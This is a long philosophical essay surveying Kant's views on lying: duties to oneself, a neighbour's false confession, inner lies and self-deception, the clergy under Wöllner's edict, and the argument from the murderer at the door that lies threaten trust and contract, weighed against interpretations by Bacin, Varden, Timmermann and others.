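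Many Kantians distinguish more generally between duties that a court could enforce, which come with a power of release, and other duties, which do not. My neighbours can let me off a debt, but not off caring about them for their own sake. Muñoz objects that a duty nobody can demand or enforce is more like moral advice. Muñoz may be right about how people ordinarily use the word "duty", but Kant had already divided duties into those that can be enforced from outside and those that cannot. He could concede that the duty not to degrade oneself is unlike a debt without weakening his position.

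Paul Schofield proposes that some duties to oneself are duties to one's own future perspective. A young smoker cannot get permission from the older man who will have lung disease, because that man's point of view does not exist yet. Muñoz replies that, by the same reasoning, nobody could agree to have a wisdom tooth removed, since the person who will sit numb and groggy in the dentist's chair cannot consent in advance. In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab adds that our choices affect what we will later care about. A man who works on a paper instead of playing video games may grow so tired of the paper that he no longer cares whether he meets the deadline.

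Schofield's theory would not help Kant much. It bases the duty to oneself on the interests and ends of the person's later self, and many liars are glad afterwards that they lied. If a lie were wrong only when the liar's later self had reason to complain, Kant would again be treating lying as a kind of imprudence.

Muñoz instead rejects premise 3. A student can release himself from having to attend a course by signing a form to drop it, but he has to go to class until he signs. Thomas Hobbes had argued that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is already free of them. Muñoz follows the philosopher G. A. Cohen in replying that the laws bind the sovereign until he repeals them. Muñoz accepts the surprising consequence that a duty to oneself that one can waive gives one no reason to comply, because choosing to act against the duty also waives it.

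Schaab thinks this gives up too much. He imagines Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother mocks it, and later blames himself. His self-reproach makes sense only if he had a reason not to destroy it. Schaab argues that people cannot release themselves as easily as Muñoz supposes. He borrows an example from Yuliya Kanygina, in which a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado, and a leading scientist does the same after deciding that the possible discovery is worth the risk. Kanygina thinks that only the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself.

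Schaab's account explains how a person could have real duties to himself, but it cannot support an exceptionless ban on lying. Someone who thinks carefully and then lies to save a life resembles the scientist, not the student, so he too could release himself from the duty. Kant needs a duty that the person cannot waive. Muñoz thinks there may be such duties, since it is wrong to torture someone for fun even if the victim agrees, but he admits that he has no theory of why they exist. Kant's theory is that nobody has the authority to give up his own dignity. The paradox does not refute this theory, but the theory applies to lying only if every lie is an offence against the liar's dignity.

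### A false confession

The lies that best fit Kant's description are cowardly or self-serving, and people often despise themselves for telling them. A much harder case is a lie that brings the liar nothing but suffering. Suppose that soldiers occupying a village are about to send a young man to a labour camp for ten years because they think he cut a telephone wire. An older neighbour knows that the young man is innocent. The neighbour did not cut the wire either, but he tells the soldiers "I did it", which is a lie by Kant's definition at 6:429, and they take him instead.

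There is a strong case that the neighbour keeps his dignity. Kant objects that lying, avarice and servility make people the playthings of their inclinations. The neighbour's fear and love of comfort both incline him to stay silent, and he overcomes them. If inner freedom means being able to act on principle against inclination, he shows a great deal of it. He does present a false appearance by pretending to be a saboteur. But Bacin explains the liar's dishonour by saying that he adopts a maxim he could not declare even to his own conscience, and the neighbour could proudly state his maxim to anyone except the soldiers.

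Kant's definition of a perfect duty also leaves open an exception for the neighbour. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Perfect duties (volkommene Pflichten)*, Kant describes such a duty in the *Groundwork* as one that allows "no exception in favor of inclination". The neighbour is not asking for that kind of exception, particularly if he hardly knows the young man and is acting only because the punishment is unjust.

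Kant's treatment of suicide offers further support. Suicide, like lying, violates a perfect duty to oneself, yet Kant raises cases of self-sacrifice as open questions (6:423–424). He asks whether it was wrong for Curtius, a legendary Roman, to go to certain death to save his country, or for a man with rabies to kill himself so that he would not harm others in his madness. Kant may not have approved of either man, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* notes his suggestion elsewhere that people owe it to themselves not to give up their lives even to save others. But he says that the courage suicide requires leaves room for respect for the humanity in one's own person (6:425). If there is room for that respect in someone who kills himself, it is hard to deny that there is room for it in the neighbour.

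A Kantian can reply that an admirable motive does not prevent an act from being degrading. A father might kneel before a camp commandant, call himself vermin and kiss the man's boots so that his son may go free. We may admire his love and still wince at what he did to himself. Kant says that a liar may have a really good end in view, but that his way of pursuing it is, by its mere form, a crime against his own person (6:430). The neighbour's sacrifice does not prove that he kept his dignity either. In lectures that Timmermann quotes, Kant says that Socrates was in a wretched state but had the greatest worth as a person, since someone who sacrifices every comfort "still [has] an inner worth". But a person could give up his comforts and act against his inner worth at the same time.

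The comparison with the father makes it plausible that the neighbour's lie costs him some dignity. It does not prove that he should have stayed silent, because most people would say the father was right to kneel. To forbid both acts, Kant has to add that dignity is beyond price, so that not even a son's freedom could make up for losing it. This would settle the matter if the two men lost their dignity, but Kant holds that nobody can. The most he can say against them, then, is that they acted as if their dignity were worthless. That does not describe the neighbour, who gives up ten years of his life because he thinks no innocent person should be treated that way, and whose conduct does not imply that he thinks little of himself.

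Kant's most powerful answer is based on the rule a liar follows. In an early note that Bacin quotes, Kant says that the question "Should I lie or not?" concerns a rule, not a motive. If the neighbour's rule is to say what he thinks unless something more important is at stake, he never fully stands behind his words. Even when he sincerely tells his wife that he is well, he does so only because he has judged that not enough depends on deceiving her. He is always prepared to use himself as a speaking machine, and this readiness degrades him, rather than one brave lie. This explains why neither the liar's motive nor his suffering makes any difference.

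The argument from dignity works well against a man who reconsiders whether to be sincere every time he speaks. But the neighbour may have a much firmer rule, never to lie except to save an innocent person from a terrible injustice. He would not think of lying to his wife about his health. Someone who would break a promise only to save a life still stands behind his promises, and there is no obvious reason why his statements should be different. A Kantian could insist that truthfulness with even one exception is not truthfulness on principle, but this assumes that the duty has no exceptions, which the argument was supposed to prove.

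Bacin suggests that, for Kant, an act that turned out to be permissible would not count as lying, because it would rest on a different maxim. On that view, the ban could remain absolute even if the neighbour did nothing wrong. But it would be absolute only because "lie" meant "impermissible untruth", which Kant's definition at 6:429 does not allow. Kant also says that good nature can lead people to lie.

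## What is the inner lie, and why did Kant think it so serious?

The neighbour who confesses to cutting the telephone wire lies to the soldiers but not to himself. He knows that he is innocent and why he is confessing. Kant thought that people can also lie to themselves, and that this is worse. He writes at 6:429 that an outer lie makes the liar contemptible in the eyes of others, while an inner lie makes him contemptible in his own.

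### Two insincere believers

Kant's two main examples (6:430) both concern religion. One man does not believe that God will judge the world. He decides that professing the belief could do no harm, and might win God's favour if God exists, so he professes it in his thoughts. Another man believes in a divine judge and flatters himself that he reveres God's law, but the only incentive he feels for obeying it is fear of punishment.

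The unbeliever misstates what he believes, and the fearful believer misstates why he obeys. Kant can count both as liars even if they say nothing aloud because, as Bacin points out, Kant regarded thinking as speaking with oneself, so a silent profession is a kind of declaration.

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant criticises the unbeliever's strategy as a "safety maxim", the principle that it is wiser to believe too much than too little. He allows that what a person professes without believing may be true (6:187). The profession is still untruthful, just as the householder lies when he tells the murderer that his friend is not at home, which is true but which he does not believe.

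### How can anyone deceive himself?

Kant says it is easy to show that people tell inner lies, but harder to explain how they can. A lie seems to require a second person whom the liar means to deceive, and deceiving oneself on purpose seems contradictory. A husband who deceives his wife about their savings has to know how little is left, while she does not. To deceive himself, he would have to both know and not know this.

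One solution is to divide the person in two. Kant's warning that a moral being may not use himself as a speaking machine might suggest that the moral being is the deceiver. Martin Sticker, whose objection Zanchet reports, thinks this is "almost completely the wrong way around", because the moral being is a person's own lawgiving reason, which cannot do anything immoral. Sticker prefers to distinguish a person's sensuous nature from his rational nature. This better explains what drives the fearful believer, but inclinations do not make declarations, so it is hard to see how they could lie. Zanchet answers that Kant's passage tells people how they ought to regard themselves, not which part of a person deceives which.

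Kant's own candidate for the second person, the one the inner liar lies to, is conscience. He pictures conscience as a court in which a person appears before an inner judge. He says that people must think of this judge as someone other than themselves (6:438), because a defendant who judged his own case would always go free. But the judge is still the liar's own conscience and knows whatever he knows, so the contradiction in lying to oneself remains.

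Laura Papish avoids this problem by not modelling self-deception on lying to others. As Zanchet explains, she takes self-deception to be a fault in how people form beliefs. Someone who cannot get rid of an unwelcome thought focuses on another that has a little evidence behind it, and ignores the usual rules for weighing evidence. The fearful believer might dwell on the one time he gave money in secret, and avoid thinking about how often he has obeyed out of fear. He never has to hold two contradictory beliefs. But on this account his self-deception looks less like a lie, because he may not be declaring anything he disbelieves.

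The contradiction arises only if an inner lie has to succeed. Kant says that the unbeliever professes a belief in a divine judge that he does not find in himself, and persuades himself only that professing it might be useful. Like the student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth, he makes an insincere declaration to someone he cannot fool. In *Theodicy and Honesty*, Wood (2026) says that a person lies to himself if he declares that he believes something while he is aware, before his conscience, of doubting it. Papish's account fits the fearful believer better than Wood's does, because the believer's own flattery seems to have deceived him.

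### Is every lie an inner lie?

On the usual reading, people tell outer lies to others and inner lies to themselves. A borrower who admits to himself that he is cheating the lender tells an outer lie but not an inner one.

Bacin rejects this reading. He observes that Kant distinguishes the lies at 6:429 by whose contempt the liar earns, not by whom he addresses. Bacin thinks Kant drops the outer lie as soon as he mentions it because losing the respect of others is a matter of prudence. The contempt that matters morally is the liar's contempt for himself, and Bacin thinks every liar earns it.

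According to Bacin, a liar such as the borrower hides his real maxim because he assumes it would not pass as a good one. He could not admit it to his own conscience either, so he can adopt it only by evading its judgment. This evasion is the inner lie, and the borrower has already committed it by the time he lies to the lender.

Bacin's reading also explains why Kant chose such unusual examples. Earlier moralists had treated insincere faith as a violation of a duty to God. Kant held that people have no moral duties to God, because they cannot interact with him, and he recast these duties as duties to oneself. Insincerity before God then means refusing the scrutiny of one's own conscience, which, on this reading, every liar does.

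On the usual reading, Kant's objection to inner lies gives no reason against lying to others if the liar is honest with himself, so Kant needs a separate argument against such lies. On Bacin's reading, a single argument covers both kinds of lie, and a defender of Kant could try to use it to justify a strict ban on lying to others.

Kant's wording mostly favours the usual reading, that an inner lie is a lie told to oneself. He was puzzled that an inner lie has no second person to deceive, and he would hardly have been if inner lies included lies told to other people. In the 1796 essay he also says that outer and inner lies can occur together or in contradiction to one another (8:421), which would be odd if every outer lie were also an inner lie. The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher, whom Bacin quotes, complained in 1803 that Kant had used one word for "two quite different concepts".

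The claim about conscience is also doubtful. A swindler may admit to himself that he is robbing a widow and that it is wrong, and not care. He hides his maxim from her but not from his conscience. Bacin could reply that the swindler still rejects the authority of his conscience by acting against it. But so does a burglar who breaks in and says nothing to anyone, so this would not explain what is special about lying. The neighbour's conscience, by contrast, may approve of his maxim. His false confession would then involve no inner lie, although it is plainly a lie by Kant's definition.

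Bacin's account is most convincing when people deceive others partly to avoid facing something themselves. A drinker who assures his wife that he can stop whenever he likes may be trying to convince himself as much as her.

### Inner lies and the origin of evil

Kant's theory of evil explains why he took inner lies so seriously. In *Religion* (6:36) he argues that not even the worst person rejects the moral law outright. People do evil by putting self-love above the moral law, which they then follow only as far as it suits them. Anyone who admitted this would have to condemn himself, so people have a strong motive to disguise it from themselves.

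Suppose a manager reports her expenses accurately because her firm checks every receipt. She has done nothing wrong, and she concludes that she is honest. Kant describes this kind of self-satisfaction at 6:38. He calls it a dishonesty "by which we throw dust in our own eyes", and says it prevents a genuine moral disposition from taking root and then spreads outwards into deceiving others. In a footnote at 6:42, he adds that respect for the moral law is feigned unless a person puts the law above every other incentive. He calls the tendency to feign this respect an inner falsehood, through which people lie to themselves about what the law demands.

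An inner lie can therefore do more damage than the fault it hides. If the manager admitted to herself that only the checks keep her honest, she would know what to change, but she has no reason to change anything while she believes she is already honest.

Kant found support for his view in the Bible, noting at 6:431 that Genesis dates the arrival of evil in the world from the first lie, not from Cain's murder of his brother. Timmermann takes this as a sign that Kant thought lying worse than murder. Kant may have meant less than that, since the first crime need not be the worst. In the 1796 essay (8:422), he calls lying the "rotten spot" in human nature. At 6:430 he uses the same image for insincerity towards oneself, and says that untruthfulness spreads from there into a person's dealings with others.

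Some interpreters go further and identify the inner lie with the evil in human nature. Bacin connects the two without identifying them, and the manager's case supports him. Her evil, in Kant's sense, is that she cares more about her own advantage than about the moral law, and her inner lie hides this from her. Her case also shows that someone can lie to herself without ever deceiving anyone else.

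### Job's friends and the Prussian clergy

Insincere faith was a practical problem in Kant's Prussia. In 1788 Johann Christoph Wöllner, the culture minister, issued an edict against clergymen and academics who departed from Lutheran doctrine. According to Wood, the authorities made suspect clergymen preach on awkward texts, such as miracle stories, and sent informants to listen. In 1791 Kant published an essay on theodicy, the attempt to defend God's wisdom and goodness against the evidence of evil in the world. Wood argues that theodicy was only a pretext and that Kant's real subject was honesty about one's convictions.

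Kant makes his point through the biblical story of Job (8:265–267), an upright man who suffers terrible misfortunes. Job's friends insist that God must be punishing him for his sins, although they cannot name any. Job replies that his conscience is clear. In Kant's view, neither side can know why Job suffers, but Job says what he thinks, while his friends speak as if God were listening and they wanted to please him. They do aloud what the unbeliever does in his thoughts. Muchnik (2026) says in *Judging The Inner Judge* that the friends embody the mendacity that Kant calls "the principal affliction of human nature" (8:267).

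Wöllner's edict cannot have been the only source of this concern. In a 1775 letter quoted by Wood, Kant had already sided with Job, "who takes it to be a sin to flatter God" and to make confessions out of fear.

Kant thought a clergyman could teach a doctrine he doubts without lying. In an essay of 1784, Kant allows the clergyman to say "Our church teaches this or that" (8:38), provided he finds nothing in the doctrine contrary to true religion. Such a clergyman declares only what his church holds. But as Wood points out, he has less room to do this, or none, if the state makes him swear to his own inner belief.

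Wood thinks that forced professions of belief eventually corrupt a person's thinking as well as his speech. Someone who has to recite a creed, and is afraid of discovering that he doubts it, will avoid asking what it means. Here an outer lie leads to an inner one, whereas in *Religion* Kant describes the corruption as spreading from inner lies to outer ones.

### From deceiving oneself to deceiving others

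Korsgaard's account of deception begins with the false promise and what the liar does to the hearer's choices, while Wilson's *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics* begins with self-deception. Wilson thinks self-deception threatens inner freedom, the capacity to act on reason against inclination. He compares moral deliberation to giving evidence to one's conscience about what one means to do and why. Self-deception falsifies that evidence, so conscience reaches the wrong verdict.

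Wilson draws a more modest connection between outer and inner lies than Bacin does. People learn about themselves partly from how others see them. Someone who misrepresents himself to his friends loses this check and can more easily go on deceiving himself. This explains what the drinker does to himself by lying to his wife, but it does not apply to a traveller who lies to a stranger about the time.

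To explain what liars do to other people, Wilson argues that nobody can exercise inner freedom for someone else, but that people can protect or damage the conditions it needs, such as being able to run one's own life and learn from one's mistakes. Both lying and carelessness can damage these conditions. If a man asks the way to a job interview, a rival candidate might misdirect him on purpose, or a passer-by might give a sloppy answer to save time. Wilson considers the rival's conduct worse, but objects to both for the same reason.

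This account permits some lies. Wilson imagines Mary, who has recently left an abusive partner, John, and is tempted to return. She asks a friend whether John would take her back. The friend knows he would, and expects the abuse to do lasting harm to Mary's ability to direct her own life. Wilson thinks the friend should first decline to answer and explain why. If Mary would take this as a yes, the friend may deceive her as a last resort, but must then also help her with whatever draws her back to John.

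Many people would agree with this verdict, but it is hard to derive from what makes self-deception wrong. If false evidence corrupts deliberation, the friend's lie corrupts Mary's. Wilson can answer that the lie protects Mary's ability to deliberate in future. But similar reasoning would sometimes justify lying to oneself. A recovering alcoholic might stay sober by convincing himself, against the evidence, that one more drink would kill him. If he may do this, self-deception is not always wrong. Otherwise, Wilson has to explain why a friend may deceive Mary but she may not deceive herself.

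Zanchet offers a different explanation, which she calls holistic because she draws on Kant's ethics as a whole and not only on his section about lying. She starts from what Kant calls personality, the freedom of a rational being under moral laws (6:223). Someone who explains away his responsibility for a wrong stops regarding himself as answerable to those laws. Zanchet takes Kant's claim that a liar renounces his personality to mean that the liar still has the capacity for morality but fails to use it. She rejects the view that outer lies are wrong because they misuse speech, and the parallel view that inner lies are wrong because they misuse a natural capacity for being truthful with oneself.

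Her account fits the manager and the fearful believer well, since both misjudge themselves as moral beings. It does not fit a woman who lies to a colleague about her age and knows she is doing it. Zanchet includes such cases by holding that every lie implies an initial self-deception, but the frank swindler is a counterexample.

### Can a duty forbid what people do not notice?

A person cannot obey a ban on self-deception if he cannot tell that he is deceiving himself. Wilson says that people can fall into this vice without realising it, and Kant held that even strenuous self-examination never fully uncovers a person's motives (4:407).

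Kant gives part of his answer in the theodicy essay (8:268), where he says that I can be wrong in a judgment I believe to be right, but not about whether I believe it or am only pretending to. The unbeliever can therefore tell that he does not believe in a judge, so he has no excuse. The fearful believer's lie is about his motive, which he may be unable to discover. But if he does not know whether he obeys from reverence or from fear, he can still avoid lying by not telling himself that it is reverence. By the standard of Kant's 1796 essay, it is a lie to present as certain what one knows to be uncertain.

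A man may also feel no uncertainty because he has never checked what he believes. Kant says that someone who tells himself that he believes, without looking inward to see whether he does, is lying (8:268–269). Similarly, a man who says that his bank account is in credit, but has stopped opening his statements, knows that he hasn't checked even though he doesn't know that he is overdrawn.

Shell (2026) argues in *Kant's Political Theodicy* that Kant here replaces sincerity as his moral ideal with conscientiousness, which means striving to be sincere. Because people can falsify their declarations even before their own conscience (8:270), they are accountable only for trying their utmost, as far as they are aware, to be honest with themselves.

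People can fulfil a duty to strive, but it is not the perfect duty that Kant set out to defend, because striving comes in degrees and it is unclear how much is enough. Too much self-scrutiny may even be harmful, and Wilson cites Kant's warning in the *Anthropology* (7:133–134) that spying on one's own involuntary thoughts leads to mental illness. Even so, Kant does not excuse inner lies that seem harmless. A lover who wants to find only good qualities in his beloved may overlook her obvious faults. Kant grants that this passes for a frailty, but adds that such insincerity towards oneself still deserves the strongest censure (6:430).

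Muchnik suspects that Kant, despite his interest in sincerity, was less than candid himself. In lectures and essays of the 1780s, Kant defended God's wisdom in ways that he rejected in his 1791 essay on theodicy, although he had argued as early as 1781 that human reason cannot know such things. Muchnik thinks that Kant never admitted the change and that one passage of the 1791 essay partly conceals it. Wood denies that Kant changed his mind, arguing that the lectures dealt with human responsibility for evil while the essay dealt with God's.

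Kant defines a lie as an intentional untruth, so a person who avoids looking at his motives tells an inner lie only if he is at some point aware of avoiding them. If he never suspected that he was doing so, he is mistaken about himself but has not lied.

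## Does every lie wrong humanity by weakening trust in what people say?

In his reply to Constant, Kant argues from what a lie does to the law rather than to the liar. In the case he discusses, a murderer pursuing a householder's friend asks whether the friend is hiding in the house, and the householder has to answer yes or no. Kant accepts that a false answer would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer out of anyone, but he thinks it would wrong humanity as a whole.

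### From one false answer to all contracts

Kant states the argument in a few sentences (8:426–427). Set out in full, it runs:

1. People make contracts by making declarations. A tenant owes rent because he declared that he would pay it and the landlord accepted.
2. Declarations can do this only if people can generally believe them.
3. A liar does what he can to bring it about that people do not believe declarations in general.
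4. He therefore does what he can to make all rights founded on contract lose their force.
5. This wrongs humanity, even if the lie wrongs no individual.

*Between formal wrongs and fatal truths* (Sánchez Polo, 2026), a review of Timmermann's book on the essay, reports Timmermann's conclusion that "humanity" here means humankind in general, not the rational nature in each person, which is its meaning in the humanity formula. On this reading, Kant objects that the householder attacks something everyone needs in order to have contractual rights, not that he uses the murderer merely as a means.

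### Why Kant leaves ethics aside

In the footnote that restricts the essay to a duty of right, Kant says he prefers not to go as far as calling untruthfulness a violation of a duty to oneself, because that belongs to ethics. He made this choice because of Constant's objection that a duty in one person corresponds to a right in another, so nobody owes the truth to a man who has no right to it. If Kant had answered that liars degrade themselves, Constant could have agreed and still said that the law should let the householder lie. Kant needed to show that a lie can be a wrong in law even when the person who hears it has no right to complain.

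The German philosopher Otfried Höffe infers from this restriction that the essay is free of "dubious rigorism", since Kant sets the moral question aside. Timmermann disagrees, arguing that an act that violates a duty of right is also morally impermissible, whatever else ethics requires. He also points out that the footnote itself shows that Kant is just as strict about lying in ethics.

The restriction makes Kant's task harder in one respect, because he connects right with an authorisation to use coercion (6:231). So somebody must in principle be able to enforce truthfulness against the householder, and it is not obvious who could do so or on whose behalf.

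### Formal and material wrong

Someone who steals a bicycle commits a material wrong, because he violates the owner's right. Kant says the householder who lies does wrong "formally, though not materially" (8:429). The householder violates no individual's right, but he infringes a principle on which rights in general depend.

Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door... One More Time*, explains the idea by comparing it with Kant's account of life without a state. Suppose two farmers live where there are no courts. Each takes disputed sheep by force, and neither wants a court to settle the matter. Kant thinks neither farmer wrongs the other, since each treats the other as he is treated. Yet both do wrong "in the highest degree" (6:307–308), because they choose to remain in a condition where nobody's possessions are safe from violence.

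In a footnote to that passage, Kant gives an example closer to lying. An army promises safe passage to a garrison that surrenders, then mistreats the soldiers as they march out. The army cannot complain if its enemy later does the same, but Kant says that such conduct takes away all validity from the concept of right. According to Sánchez Polo, Timmermann regards formal wrong as an innovation of the essay. Since this footnote already distinguishes formal from material wrong, the innovation must be Kant's claim that a lie to a murderer is a formal wrong.

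The comparison does not help Kant much. The farmers reject courts and the army breaks an agreement, but the householder has agreed to nothing and would presumably welcome the police. His lie does not show that he wants people to live without secure rights.

Kant calls formal wrong "much worse" than an injustice to an individual. Taken literally, this would make the householder's lie worse than the murder he is trying to prevent. Kant argues that a person can commit an injustice against an individual without holding a principle that permits it. A hungry man may steal a loaf on impulse while still believing that theft is wrong, whereas a person who reserves the right to lie has adopted a principle that makes truthfulness conditional. Kant imagines a man being asked whether he intends to tell the truth in what he is about to say. An honest man would resent the question, but one who first asks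 permission to consider possible exceptions is, Kant says, already potentially a liar.

This reason applies to people who claim a right to lie, but not to everyone who lies. A terrified householder might blurt out "He isn't here" without any view about when lying is permissible, and be ashamed of it afterwards. His lie is as impulsive as the theft of the loaf. Kant's explanation of why formal wrong is worse therefore gives no reason to think this lie is worse than a theft.

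### The argument in the lectures

Kant had used a similar argument about twenty years earlier. In the student notes from his ethics lectures of the 1770s (27:447), he considers a man who has been cheated and cheats the swindler in return. The swindler has no grounds to complain, but the man is still a liar, because he has acted against the right of humanity by violating the condition under which a human society can exist.

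In another example from the notes, a person who spreads false news may wrong nobody in particular, but he wrongs humankind, because if everyone did the same, people could not satisfy their desire for knowledge. Nobody can experience everything firsthand, so people have to learn much of what they know from others.

Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, describes the theory behind these lectures as a tacit social contract that people enter to exchange information. A liar breaks this contract. The idea that a lie can wrong humankind without wronging the hearer is therefore older than the 1797 essay. But in the lectures the liar endangers society and shared knowledge, while in the essay he endangers the rights that people acquire by making contracts.

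### One lie among a million statements

Step 3 of the argument seems to be that lies make people less willing to believe one another. Lies certainly can have this effect when there are enough of them. But Kant needs to show that every lie wrongs humanity, and the effect of a single lie is usually too small to matter.

Suppose people in a country make a million statements a day, of which 10,000 are lies. If one more of these statements were a lie, the proportion of lies would rise from 1% to 1.0001%. This change would not lead any landlord to ask for a larger deposit or make contracts harder for courts to enforce.

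One could reply that the 10,000 lies together do serious damage and that each liar is responsible for a share of it. Suppose the lies cost the country 1,000,000 a day in guarantees, background checks and lawyers' fees. Each lie then costs 100 on average, which is a good reason not to lie to save 50. Shared responsibility therefore supports a presumption against lying, but a large enough benefit, such as saving a friend from murder, could outweigh it.

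The causal reading also misidentifies which acts wrong humanity. The householder's lie may never be discovered, and then it reduces nobody's trust. A journalist who truthfully reports that a bank has been deceiving its customers may lead thousands of people to stop believing bankers. If weakening trust were what wrongs humanity, the journalist would do far more wrong than the householder. Honest mistakes would also wrong humanity, since a surveyor who often gets boundaries wrong makes people distrust surveyors even if he always says what he believes.

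Kant says that when I lie, I cause declarations to lose credit "so far as in me lies". This would exaggerate the effect of a single lie, because someone who wanted to destroy trust could do far more than give one false answer to one murderer. The phrase makes better sense if it concerns what would follow from the principle on which the liar acts.

### A right to lie

On this second reading, the danger comes from permitting lies. Kant writes that the laws of contract would become uncertain and useless "if even the least exception to them were admitted" (8:427). Admitting an exception means recognising a rule that allows some lies, and such a rule can make rights insecure even if nobody uses it.

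Suppose the law let people make insincere promises whenever sincerity would seriously disadvantage them. In autumn a farmer sincerely promises to deliver grain to a miller in spring, and he does deliver it. But during the winter the miller does not know whether the promise was sincere, so he cannot safely promise flour to the baker. The permission has weakened the miller's position even though the farmer never lied. This argument avoids the arithmetical objection because the damage no longer depends on how many lies people tell.

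Timmermann traces the argument to Johann David Michaelis, a theologian and orientalist who published a pamphlet on the duty to tell the truth at Göttingen in 1750. *Кант і брехня як загроза епістемічній та моральній автономії людини* (Іващенко, 2026), a Ukrainian review of Timmermann's book, quotes the heading of the relevant paragraph, in which Michaelis claims that contracts lose their binding force if people are permitted to tell untruths. Michaelis adds that the human race would be ruined if contracts were invalid, or even if people could not be certain whether they were valid, which is the kind of uncertainty the miller faces.

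Timmermann writes in his summary that for Kant "lying, or a right to lie" threatens the possibility of contracts. Lying and a right to lie need to be considered separately. The miller's case shows that a broad legal right to make insincere promises would be harmful, but not that each person who lies does that harm, because many liars claim no right to lie. A swindler may know that he is doing wrong and hope that the law keeps forbidding fraud, so that people stay trusting enough for him to cheat them.

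Kant could answer that every liar acts on a maxim, and that we should ask what would happen if that maxim were a law for everyone. The argument would then be another use of the universal law test, and we would again have to decide how narrowly to describe the maxim, which is difficult. It would also no longer be clear what the mention of contracts adds.

Contracts may also depend less on sincerity than Kant supposes. A tenant who signs a lease with no intention of paying still owes the rent, because courts generally hold people to what they have declared, whatever they secretly intended. A false promise therefore usually leaves the other party's right intact, although the right may be worthless if the tenant has vanished. A right to lie in negotiations would threaten contracts more seriously if it also released people from their agreements, but a law could permit the lies and still enforce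 the agreements.

### Can a lie be a wrong in law if it wrongs no one?

Varden defends Kant by reading the essay alongside the Doctrine of Right, and she notes that Jacob Weinrib took a similar approach in a 2008 article. She begins with a passage that seems to contradict the essay. At 6:238 Kant says that a person is authorised to tell others things, "whether what he says is true and sincere or untrue and insincere", because words alone take nothing from the hearers, who can decide whether to believe them. According to Varden, a lie wrongs another person in law only if it damages his reputation or is part of negotiating a contract, because only those lies deprive him of something that is his.

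The householder's lie does neither, and Varden agrees that it does not wrong the murderer. She argues that it is still a wrong in general, because lying is incompatible with the trust people need to deal with one another by consent. Her version of the argument goes beyond contracts, since asking a stranger for directions and arranging a meeting also work only if people tell the truth.

Timmermann thinks the essay simply conflicts with the Doctrine of Right, although Kant published both in the same year. Varden can explain why the hearer has no complaint in either text, but it is harder for her to explain why Kant says people are *authorised* to speak insincerely if doing so wrongs humanity. She could take him to mean only that the hearer has no right to object, but Kant does not say this.

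Enforcement raises a further problem. In Varden's view, courts may punish a lie as a wrong against everyone only when somebody lies to a public official or while acting as one. A witness who commits perjury lies to an institution that represents the whole public, and a minister who lies about her official conduct uses that institution for private ends. The householder speaks as one private person to another, so his lie as such is not punishable. But if no court may punish it, and the murderer may not demand the truth, it is unclear why truthfulness towards the murderer should be a duty of right. Kant answers that a benevolent lie may escape punishment merely by accident, and that external laws can still condemn it as wrong (8:427).

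Kant thinks it is only an accident when the lie does no damage. The householder is liable if his lie sends the murderer after a friend who has already slipped out. Varden compares him to a man who gives a stranger false directions into a dangerous district, where someone robs the stranger. Because the man deceived the stranger about the circumstances in which he was acting, he is partly responsible for the robbery. A householder who tells the truth does not take on this responsibility.

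In *Truthiness and Consequences in the Public Use of Reason*, Edwards (2008) suggests that this contrast seems arbitrary. Kant says that if a truthful answer leads the murderer to his victim, the death is an accident for which the householder is not to blame. Edwards asks why the death is not equally an accident if the householder lies and the murderer happens to meet the friend outside. In both cases another man commits the murder. Varden could reply that people are liable for the unforeseen results of wrongful acts, such as a crash caused by speeding, but not for those of lawful acts. That rule is reasonable, but applying it to the householder assumes that his lie was wrongful. His liability therefore depends on the argument from trust and cannot support it.

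Edwards also doubts that someone can wrong humanity without wronging any human being. Timmermann's interpretation offers a partial answer. As Sánchez Polo explains it, humankind holds an abstract right of its own, so an act can be a wrong in law without wronging any individual. Similarly, a person who forges one banknote and burns it before anyone sees it has cheated nobody, yet most legal systems would treat the forgery as a crime against the public. But a currency has an issuer and laws governing who may print it. Kant would still have to explain why every declaration, including an answer given under threat, belongs to a common system that the speaker may not tamper with.

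Although Edwards rejects a ban on every lie, he thinks the argument succeeds for some political lies. He imagines officials who lie to a legislature to get its approval for a war. The legislators decide for all citizens, and the lie prevents them from judging whether the war is compatible with everyone's freedom under law. The lie therefore wrongs everyone they represent, and Edwards concludes that the officials must be prosecuted. This case is much stronger than the householder's, partly because it does not require a wrong without a victim. Varden and Edwards agree that lies to public institutions are the clearest legal wrongs, but only Varden holds that private lies to a murderer are also legal wrongs.

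Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, thinks that Kant's position "cannot be salvaged", but he offers an explanation of why Kant held it. Kant regarded truthfulness as a necessary condition for any legal order. The right to life has a lower status because it is one of the particular rights people have within that order. Mertens finds evidence for this in Kant's defence of the death penalty against the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria. If a state may take a life under its laws, the right to life cannot be unconditional, but the duty that makes laws possible still can be. This would explain how Kant could rank truthfulness above the friend's safety. It does not show that one lie endangers the legal order. An order that protected contracts by giving up the innocent would also serve the people living under it badly.

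Of these readers, Timmermann criticizes the argument itself most harshly, calling it "woefully inadequate philosophically". Unlike Varden, he does not think reading the essay as a work about law makes its conclusion easier to accept.

### A permission to lie to aggressors

The miller had reason to worry because the permission to lie in his case was broad and he could not tell when it applied. A narrower permission might not damage trust in this way. Suppose a country passes a law that allows people to lie to anyone who is about to use the answer to commit a violent crime, and everybody knows about it. If a bank then lends money to a baker, both know that the law does not allow them to lie to each other, so it gives neither of them any reason to doubt the other.

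If people were permitted to lie to violent criminals, the answers they give to those criminals would lose credit. Murderers might learn to disbelieve householders, which would make the permission less useful. But contracts don't depend on murderers being able to find their victims.

Kant would object that exceptions destroy the universality that makes something a principle (8:430). But a rule can contain a condition and still apply to everyone. "Do not strike anyone except in defence against an attack" is as universal as "Do not strike anyone", because both bind every person in the same way. Kant accepts a rule of this kind about force. Varden notes that, in Kant's view, people may use violence to stop an aggressor even where there is no state.

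A more practical objection is that people would abuse the permission. A debtor might persuade himself that a creditor who threatens to take his house is an aggressor, and lie about his savings. But the same danger exists with self-defence, since frightened or angry people sometimes attack others who meant them no harm. Courts deal with it by asking whether the threat was real and the response reasonable, and the right of self-defence has not made everyone's physical safety uncertain.

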